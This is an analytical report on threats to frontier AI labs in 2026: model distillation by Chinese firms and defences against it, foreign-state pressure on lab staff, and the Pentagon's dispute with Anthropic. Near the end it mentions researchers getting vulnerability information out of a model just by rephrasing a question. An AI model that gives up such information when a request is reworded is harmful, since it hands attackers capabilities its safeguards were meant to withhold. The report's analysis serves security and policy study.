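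China's commerce ministry made a fuller case, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, and said the accusations had no legal basis. It added that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The point about American companies is only partly fair, because Chinese developers who publish their models' weights usually permit others to build on them, while the American labs had forbidden the copying.

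### Is it state theft?

A customer might use an ordinary account, pay for every answer, and break only the rule against training a competing model on them. "Theft" is a strange word for this, because the customer takes only what the lab sells. The campaigns Anthropic described were worse, because the companies used false accounts to buy what the lab had refused to sell them.

American law protects labs most clearly through contracts. A lab can close the account of a customer who copies its model and sue for breach of its terms, although collecting damages from a company in Beijing would be difficult. Copyright helps less, because it protects human authorship and the labs' terms generally give customers whatever rights exist in the answers.

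Trade secret law is less settled. The federal statute allows people to discover a secret by reverse engineering but not by misrepresentation, and someone who distils a model through thousands of fake accounts is arguably doing both. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a database of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The ruling helps the labs, but that bot copied an existing database, whereas a model produces its answers only when a customer asks for them. Quartz (2026) reported that Congress has also considered legislation aimed at Chinese firms that distil American models without permission.

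The case that the Chinese state is responsible is weaker. The agencies said only that Beijing probably knew. Under the usual rule in international law, a state is responsible for what a private company does if it directs or controls the conduct, and knowing about it isn't enough. Awareness after February 2026 also proves very little, because Anthropic had published its accusation on its own website, where officials in Beijing could read it.

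American prosecutors treated Linwei Ding's theft from Google as economic espionage. To treat the copying the same way, they would have to prove that the companies took trade secrets and at least knew that this would benefit the Chinese government. The government may well have benefited. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military procurement requests, which found that the armed forces want to use AI, including DeepSeek's models, for tasks such as surveillance and targeting.

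American labs also trained their models on other people's work. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had earlier ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. So Anthropic benefits from a rule that lets it train models on books without their authors' permission, but objects when competitors train models on Claude's answers. It can reply that Claude's users agree to terms that forbid this, while people who buy a book make no such agreement with its author, though authors may not find that reply satisfying.

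On the public evidence, these campaigns look like copying by private companies, often through fraud, rather than state theft. The Chinese government probably knew about the copying and did not stop it.

### How much of China's progress it explains

The American agencies attribute most of Chinese labs' progress to distillation. Anthropic says that the labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training bill misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent goes further, saying that because Chinese companies distil American models, they "can never get ahead of us".

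The accusations that critics doubted most concerned Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July 2026. Moonshot said the model outperformed every other model except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Kratsios quickly accused the company of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. Researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

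Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the start-up Snorkel AI, thought the timing made it almost impossible for Moonshot to have distilled Fable 5 to make K3. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as saying that Fable 5 had been publicly available only since July 1, and that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Moonshot had slightly longer, because Anthropic sold Fable 5 for a few days in June before export controls interrupted sales. Developers also tend to use distilled answers late in training, after the most expensive part. Hancock's argument therefore counts strongly against Moonshot having built K3 from Fable 5, but less against it having used Fable 5 to improve a nearly finished model. Anthropic did report one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026.

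The exchanges that Anthropic counted are a small amount of data compared with what a model is first trained on. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (a guess), the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as many. But DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples for one late stage of R1's training, so the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the company would be substantial at that stage, equal to nearly a fifth of the examples.

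Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, believes distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He is probably right that copied answers matter less, but reinforcement learning needs tasks and graders, and Anthropic says the copiers used Claude to produce both. Wildeford adds that a copied skill gives the copier a better starting point for its next model.

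A fair guess is that distillation saves Chinese labs some months on each new skill that American models demonstrate, but much less on the underlying model, which they still have to design and train themselves. The agencies infer that distillation is "the core" from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence shows how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the American answers, which only the Chinese labs can do.

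### Defences, and what they do to honest users

The agencies recommend that labs detect suspicious accounts and behaviour, subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share what they learn with other companies.

Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because copiers most often exploited those routes to open fake accounts. The stricter checks also burden honest users in these groups. Simple limits on each account achieve little, because the campaigns Anthropic described averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account and the one OpenAI described averaged four requests. Labs therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing, or one prompt sent tens of thousands of times with small changes.

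Even a good detector will flag many innocent customers. If a lab has 10 million accounts and copiers hold 24,000 of them, a detector that catches 90% of the copiers' accounts and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest will flag about 21,600 accounts held by copiers and 49,900 held by innocent customers.

This is a serious problem for the advice to worsen answers subtly. A customer whose account the lab closes by mistake can complain, but one who gets slightly worse code may never know why. Copiers are more likely to notice because, according to the advisory, they run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

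Hiding a model's reasoning prevents all users from seeing how it reached an answer or where it went wrong. Showing a summary instead is a compromise, but in *The Distillation Game* the student model still learned something from summaries. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes having the teacher reason properly and then rewrite its working so that a student learns less from it. Two capable student models did worse after training on the rewritten text. When the teacher was told to write unhelpful working from the start, the student's accuracy stayed within 3% of what it achieved with normal text. A lab that used the rewriting method would be showing its customers working that it had deliberately made less useful for training other models.

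A lab can also put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in its model's outputs and later test whether a competitor's model has picked it up. This could provide the kind of evidence that was missing in the argument over Kimi K3, though it doesn't prevent copying. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes the whole field as being at an early stage.

By July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun working together against copying, according to Сизов (2026) in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*. ASIS International reported that the White House also plans to share information with the labs and help them coordinate, though Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten China's labs. Sharing information is the best defence against a copier who spreads requests across several companies. But it also means that competitors exchange information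 about their customers, and someone flagged by mistake at one lab could have trouble with all of them.

A lab can rule out this kind of copying by outsiders only by not selling the model. Anthropic's Model 2 has no customers who could distill it, but somebody could still steal its weights or approach the people who built it.

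## How foreign states put pressure on researchers

A foreign state that wants something from a lab's staff can get its own person hired, tempt an employee with an offer, threaten one, or simply frighten people. Each method needs a different defence, and the public evidence is much better for some than for others, though newspapers tend to call them all espionage.

Infiltration means joining a company under a false identity. Inducement means offering a genuine employee something attractive, such as money or a better job. Coercion means threatening to make an employee worse off unless they comply. Harassment means following, contacting or exposing people to frighten them, whether or not anyone asks them for anything.

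| Method | Who ends up helping the state | What the lab might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | A new employee who is not who they claim to be | Documents, references or a location that don't match |
| Inducement | An employee who wants the reward | Unexplained money or a new business interest |
| Coercion | An employee who fears what will happen if they refuse | Often nothing |
| Harassment | Possibly nobody | Complaints from frightened staff |

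### Offers and threats

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in a 1969 essay that an offer improves on the normal course of events for the person who receives it, while a threat makes it worse. This distinction helps identify coercion when a state words a threat as a favour. If officials stop a researcher's mother from leaving the country, then promise to let her go in return for a document, they are coercing the researcher, because they caused the problem they are offering to solve.

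The difference also affects which defences work. In this invented example, 0 is how well off the researcher would be if nobody had approached them, and helping the state makes them 3 points worse off because of guilt and the risk of prison.

| | Refuses | Helps | Helps, after the lab doubles the cost to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a reward worth 5 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Threatened with a loss of 10 | −10 | −3 | −6 |

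At first, the researcher does better by helping, whether bribed or threatened. If closer monitoring and harsher penalties double the expected loss from helping, the bribe stops working but the threat still works, because helping (−6) is still better for the researcher than refusing (−10). A lab that deters researchers from taking bribes may therefore still have little protection against a serious threat. Reporting the threat may not remove it, because the FBI can't guard the researcher's brother in another country, even if it arrests a handler in San Francisco.

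Spies often combine threats with payment. In the mid-1950s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men. This was a crime in Britain at the time, and the KGB threatened to expose him. It also paid him, and he gave it naval secrets until his arrest in 1962.

### What a state can threaten

A state can most easily threaten an employee's relatives when those relatives live within its reach. Some of the best evidence comes from Saudi Arabia's treatment of its critics. Saad Aljabri, a former senior Saudi official, fled the country and ended up in Toronto. His son Khalid told NPR (2020) that the crown prince's first text message after Aljabri left was cordial, but the messages later became threatening. The New Arab reports that the crown prince imprisoned some of Khalid's siblings. The same person can start with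 friendly messages and move on to coercion, so an employee who replies to a polite offer may not know that threats could follow.

Living abroad gives only partial protection. The Daily Herald cites an FBI bulletin saying that since at least 2017, Saudi government agents and Saudi nationals living in the United States have monitored, harassed and threatened the government's critics there. People who go home run a bigger risk. Connecticut Public (2022) broadcast an interview about a Saudi prince who studied at Northeastern University in Boston and returned to Saudi Arabia during the pandemic. A Saudi court sentenced him to 30 years in prison over conversations about a jailed relative, including calls he had made from a public phone in Boston.

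An exit ban stops someone from leaving a country. In 2018 Chinese officials prevented two American siblings from flying home after a family visit. Their family said the ban was meant to force their father, a former bank executive wanted for fraud, to return to China. The siblings left China in 2021. A researcher who works in California could likewise be stopped from leaving China after visiting parents there, and the parents could be stopped from visiting California.

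States can also use passports and visas to apply pressure. A home government can refuse to renew a researcher's passport, which makes it hard to keep a visa and therefore a job. Researchers whose visas depend on their jobs also take a bigger risk if they tell their employer that a state has approached them, since the employer might decide that firing them is safest.

Debts can also put pressure on researchers. The China Scholarship Council, a state body that pays for many Chinese students to study abroad, generally requires them to return for two years and to name guarantors who may have to repay the money if they don't. This gives the state a financial claim on people close to the student. Other countries' scholarships have return rules too, and wanting graduates to come back isn't sinister in itself.

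A state could blackmail a researcher with information about an affair, a crime or an earlier favour. It can also create the secret itself, for example by paying a researcher $2,000 for a harmless report on public research. If the researcher doesn't tell their employer, the state can threaten to reveal the payment when it later asks for something more harmful. Blackmail works only while the secret lasts, so an employee who can confess without losing their job is harder to blackmail.

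These examples show what some states have been willing to do to critics, fugitives and their families. None involved an AI lab, and a state might treat a valuable researcher more gently than a dissident.

### Why a coerced employee can seem loyal

A coerced employee may show none of the signs that companies usually look for when they watch for insider threats, which are grievances, unexplained wealth or sympathy for a rival. They may like their colleagues, believe in the lab's mission and receive nothing for what they hand over. They might sincerely argue for stricter security, because they could then tell their handler that they can't open a file. If they copy only documents that their job already lets them read, their activity may look normal in the computer logs.

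Researchers threatened by a foreign state would probably be under stress, but so are many other people. Suppose that in a lab with 5,000 employees, 500 go through a bereavement, a divorce or a serious illness in the family each year, and two face a threat from a foreign state. If all 502 seem equally distracted, only about one in 250 of them is a security problem. Searching for employees with relatives abroad would also produce a long list of people, almost all of them innocent, and would be unfair to them.

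### Applicants under false names

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it and that it expected this to continue, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. The company also warned them that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

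Only the first warning describes something that has already happened. Calling a past event hypothetical is legally dangerous, so the second warning's hypothetical wording is mild evidence that Anthropic knew of no serious case of pressure on its staff when it filed in October. But a coerced employee would try to hide the pressure, and Anthropic could have considered a minor approach too small to mention.

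The statement about false identities also has limits, because an applicant doesn't necessarily get the job and someone using a false name doesn't necessarily work for a state. The best-known scheme of this kind is North Korean. American prosecutors say that North Korea has placed large numbers of remote technology workers in Western companies under stolen or borrowed identities, mainly to earn money for the government. In July 2025 a judge sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept their work laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. A month later Anthropic reported that North Korean workers were using Claude to get through interviews and then do the work.

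Somebody who joins a lab for the salary is less worrying than a spy sent to copy its model, but may still steal from it. The FBI has warned that some of these workers copied their employers' code and demanded money for it after the companies discovered them.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on October 9, 2026. OpenAI fired him, according to the Associated Press's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports from his LinkedIn profile that he joined the company in 2025 and had previously worked at Meta. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

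Prosecutors allege that a Saudi former OpenAI engineer plugged an audio recorder into the back of a television in a conference room used by executives. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the device allegedly worked for several days and encrypted what it stored. Prosecutors also say he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a recorder that ran continuously, responded to speech and let someone listen live.

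In a filing before Alfozan's detention hearing, prosecutors alleged that he was often in contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). If true, this was an inducement, and quite possibly a lawful one, since companies and governments routinely recruit AI engineers. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve "his own business prospects", help a foreign government, or both, but they did not say that Saudi Arabia had directed the recording.

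His travel plans looked more suspicious. Prosecutors said he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12, three days after the arrest, and that his wife and son left without him. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors alleged a Saudi military official bought the family's business-class tickets. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said the offer "seems like a blank check" and kept him in jail as a flight risk.

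The offer of bail is weak evidence that Alfozan was spying, because Saudi officials have paid bail for citizens accused of crimes unrelated to espionage. It is, however, a good reason to worry that he might flee. In 2017 a Saudi student in Oregon, charged over a fatal hit-and-run, disappeared before his trial and returned home after the consulate had put up $100,000 for his bail.

On November 24 Tse decided to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and orders to stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. Alfozan was to provide $500,000, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors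 answered that the defence was assuming, without support, that their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting.

The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that a judge was to hear the motion on December 3. Prosecutors argued that his connections to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with officials, gave him a reason to leave. This argument concerns whether he would appear for trial, and doesn't supply what Tse said was missing.

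An earlier case explains why investigators took the Saudi contacts seriously. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed media partnerships at Twitter, of failing to register as a Saudi agent and of other charges. Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter* (2023) describes a related allegation that Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at the company, looked up users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which could help reveal where users were. Prosecutors said Abouammo received a luxury watch and large payments, so his case also involved inducement. His conviction makes it more plausible that Saudi officials would recruit someone at OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether they recruited Alfozan.

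If the charge is true, an employee working under his own name got a microphone into a room where OpenAI's executives met. That would be a serious security failure whoever he was working for. But the only public sign of state pressure is the alleged job offers, and nobody has publicly accused Saudi Arabia of threatening him.

### Following employees home from Palantir

In November federal prosecutors charged a Russian, Igor D'iu, with acting as an agent of Moscow and stalking employees of a technology company. The indictment doesn't name the company, but its description matches Palantir, which makes data and AI software for armies and businesses. Martin (2026) describes the allegations in detail in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*.

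D'iu's handlers allegedly recruited him over Telegram and paid him three instalments of $15,000 in cash. They sent him dossiers on employees, including their home addresses, relatives, careers and "strengths and weaknesses". He allegedly knocked on employees' doors disguised as a food delivery driver to find out who lived there. Police became involved after he followed a woman from the office for nearly 30 miles, running a red light as she tried to get away. She called 911 and found a patrol car, and D'iu told police he had wanted to ask her on a date.

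A Russian national indicted in the US for stalking Palantir employees told investigators that his handlers had said he was working for "the Motherland", and that they were targeting the company because it was helping Ukraine. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026) quotes a Justice Department statement describing a state-sponsored operation to "target and harass" staff.

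The purpose may have gone beyond harassment. D'iu is also accused of photographing employees' laptop screens in cafés and carrying Wi-Fi equipment that let his handlers remotely collect data from people nearby. A delivery driver's disguise would be of little use to someone who only wanted to frighten employees. The dossiers could have helped with harassment, but a list of a person's relatives and weaknesses would be at least as useful for bribing or blackmailing them.

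It is not clear from the court filings whether he obtained any data, and none of the allegations concern the theft of an AI model. Palantir is not a frontier lab, and its work for Ukraine made it a target, which a company without military customers might not be. The case matters to labs mostly because it suggests that a hostile state has been willing to have technology workers followed home in California. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have employees in the same region.

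### The Nvidia affair

According to Constantin, the Financial Times described a case at Nvidia, whose chips labs use to train and run their models, as well as those at OpenAI and Palantir. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly admitted to employees in November that he had had an extramarital relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese spy.

He didn't name the woman, but the New York Times had already reported officials' suspicions about Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen who is not related to him. Scribner (2026) summarises the reporting in *What we know about the mystery woman*. Alice Huang used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her to learn about Jensen Huang and influence his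 views on selling AI chips to Chinese firms. It is unclear what, if anything, she told Beijing. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe she had obtained trade secrets, and China denied the allegations.

Jensen Huang resigned in November and got his job back later that month, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still set to testify before Congress next week* (2026). In a statement reported in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026), he denied giving Alice Huang confidential information. At a Senate hearing on December 3, he acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

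The following week, Gooding (2026), in *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows*, reported that the Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to divert American technology to China, partly on Megaspeed's behalf. The New York Times also reported that several Megaspeed executives had been in contact with China's main spy agency. Both reports make the company look worse, but neither establishes that Alice Huang got anything from Jensen Huang.

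If the allegations are right, China was trying to influence a decision about chip exports through a personal relationship. Of the four methods, this is closest to inducement, since no one has reported a false identity or a threat. The affair could have become a means of blackmail while it was secret, but Huang's admission removed most of that leverage. The alleged aim was access to chips, which a state would need to make much use of a stolen model.

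### China's intelligence law and its own researchers

American officials who fear Chinese pressure on researchers often cite China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for such help, and Article 10 lets them operate abroad. Anyone who obstructs their work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases.

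Read literally, Article 7 covers every Chinese citizen, including any who work at OpenAI. China's government says critics quote it out of context, because Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights and people's lawful interests. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then premier, said Beijing did not ask Chinese companies to spy on other countries and never would. Jeremy Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law, thinks both sides make too much of the wording, because a government that its courts can't restrain could make the same demands without the law.

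Daum's argument is persuasive. Chinese police can't enforce Article 7 in California, so officials who wanted to use it against a researcher there would need to threaten something else, such as a relative or the researcher's ability to return home safely. A researcher who has become an American citizen usually has no duty under the law but may still have parents in Shanghai. The article applies to about 1.4 billion people, so a lab can learn almost nothing from it about whether a particular employee is under pressure.

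China has also restricted its own AI specialists. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the US government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and describe their meetings when they returned. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports.

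These restrictions apply to people working in China, so they are not evidence that China coerces staff at American labs. Officials seem to have imposed them partly out of fear that the Americans would coerce Chinese researchers. But the restrictions make an exit ban more plausible, because a government that limits travel by DeepSeek's engineers might also be reluctant to let a visiting Anthropic engineer leave.

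### Is anyone coercing frontier lab staff?

No state is publicly known to have threatened a frontier lab employee to get a model or a research secret. The Financial Times's November coverage of espionage against technology companies included no such case. RAND lists extortion as a route to a model's weights, but that doesn't mean anyone has tried it on a lab.

The closest evidence comes from universities. In May 2025 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, reported claims that Chinese officials pressed Chinese students at Stanford to pass on information about their research, including work on AI. Most of its sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check the claims. If the claims are accurate, the officials would already know how to reach any of those students who now work at frontier labs.

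The fear is therefore mostly an inference from three facts: states want what labs have, some of them threaten people's families for other purposes, and many lab employees have relatives within those states' reach. MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers working at American institutions had taken their first degrees in China, slightly more than had taken them in the United States. This gives some idea of how many people China could try to pressure, but the study did not measure how many it has approached.

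Coercion also has disadvantages for the state. The victim may go to the FBI, and a threat can make an enemy of someone who might have helped willingly. A generous job offer is safer and may be legal. Research for the US Defense Department on Americans who spied in the decades after 1947 found that few were coerced, while many wanted money or felt loyal to another country. These cases are an imperfect guide to AI labs because most of the spies were American citizens, often with security clearances, and the research covered only those who were caught.

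At least one state has probably tried to pressure someone at a frontier lab, given how many people the labs employ and how much their work is worth. But coercion is probably not the main way secrets get out, since employees can change jobs and take years of experience with them. Linwei Ding, for example, copied Google's files, and prosecutors have not described any threat against him.

The cases so far offer little evidence that announcing a dangerous capability brings pressure on staff. D'iu's handlers allegedly chose their target because of Ukraine, the alleged operation against Nvidia concerned chips, and the Saudi royal allegedly wanted to hire an engineer. So few cases can't settle the question, especially since the most successful operations are the least likely to reach a court. Labs could provide better evidence by publishing how many employees report foreign approaches each year,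 and how many of those approaches involved threats. The figures would leave out anyone too frightened to report, but they would show whether reports rise after an announcement like the one about Mythos.

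## Pressure from a lab's own government

In 2026 the American government cut Anthropic off from military work and later forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models. Court records describe the government's pressure on the company in detail, whereas nobody has shown publicly that a foreign state coerced a frontier lab's staff.

A government can regulate a lab, bargain with it as a customer, punish it for speaking out, or take it over. American law treats these very differently.

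| | What the government does | When it is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Sets rules the company has to follow | A statute allows the rule, and the company can challenge it in court |
| Procurement bargaining | Refuses to buy unless the company accepts its terms | Nearly always, if officials follow the purchasing rules |
| Retaliation | Punishes the company for protected speech | Never, unless officials would have done the same without the speech |
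| Seizure | Takes the company or control of it | The law authorises it, and the government pays fair compensation |

Regulation and seizure are coercive even when lawful, because the company has no choice. Bargaining becomes coercive when the customer threatens to do more than stop buying. If the Pentagon only stops buying Claude, Anthropic is no worse off than if the two had never done business. Telling other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic as well would leave it much worse off, so that is a threat by Nozick's test. Retaliation is harder to identify, because officials can give a false reason for canceling a contract or opening an investigation.

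### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms let the military use Claude in some ways that ordinary customers can't, including for offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic relied on the contract to prevent these uses because it had no technical way to enforce the limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

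In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradict each other because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to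 it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company "radical left" and "woke". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

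The government normally uses this power against suppliers who might sabotage its computer systems. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use, in September 2025. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court.

### Two courts, two answers

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
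|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence purchasing law that Congress first passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Also under challenge | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | Nothing else |
| Early decision | Blocked the measures on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, September 25 |

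In California, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have responded the same way without the speech, not merely that it could have.

Judge Rita Lin relied largely on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo said the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that Anthropic's refusal alone would have led to the designation. Lin noted that the same restrictions had applied for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government also argued that it would not have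 kept negotiating if it had been punishing speech. Lin concluded from the negotiations that officials could accept Anthropic's position in private but wanted to make a public example of the company.

This finding is persuasive but open to dispute. On February 24 Hegseth tied his threat to the contract terms, which looks like hard bargaining. But bargaining over a military contract doesn't explain an order to civilian agencies, such as the one that regulates housing finance, or a ban on private deals unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed that ban. They also said they would have worried about Anthropic tampering with its models whatever the contract said, so by their own account accepting the terms would not have resolved their concern.

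By then, the government's security case had mostly failed. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or switch off a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models and argued instead that it did not trust the company. Lin ruled that officials had also violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting without giving it a chance to correct the misunderstanding. She rejected a separate claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers, and said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

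The appeals court reached a different result under the other statute. In April it had said the case raised "novel and difficult questions". But it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the September majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

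The judges had hinted at their views at a hearing in May. Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, suggested setting aside the fear of a kill switch, because the Pentagon would still be relying on an unpredictable model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted that AI models in general are unpredictable. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust, and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach.

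The government says the rulings don't conflict because the designations are "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). That is formally right, but the rulings are hard to reconcile on whether the Pentagon may treat a supplier as a security risk because it doesn't trust the supplier. If distrust and an unpredictable model are enough, the Pentagon could exclude any frontier lab it fell out with. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind when it passed the law. In the government's favor, judges know less than the Pentagon about military risk, and keeping one product out of military systems is much milder than what Trump and Hegseth announced in February.

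On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Those cases are encouraging for Anthropic, but they are a small sample.

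### The export order of June 12

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check every user's nationality, and restored them on July 1.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. American export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Unless the order exempted staff, a ban on foreign nationals would therefore seem to cover an Indian or British researcher at Anthropic's San Francisco office, and would have stopped some of the people who built the models from working on them.

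Amazon, whose warning helped prompt the order, is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, cites reports that Amazon's researchers got information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable just by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without the rephrasing. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding.

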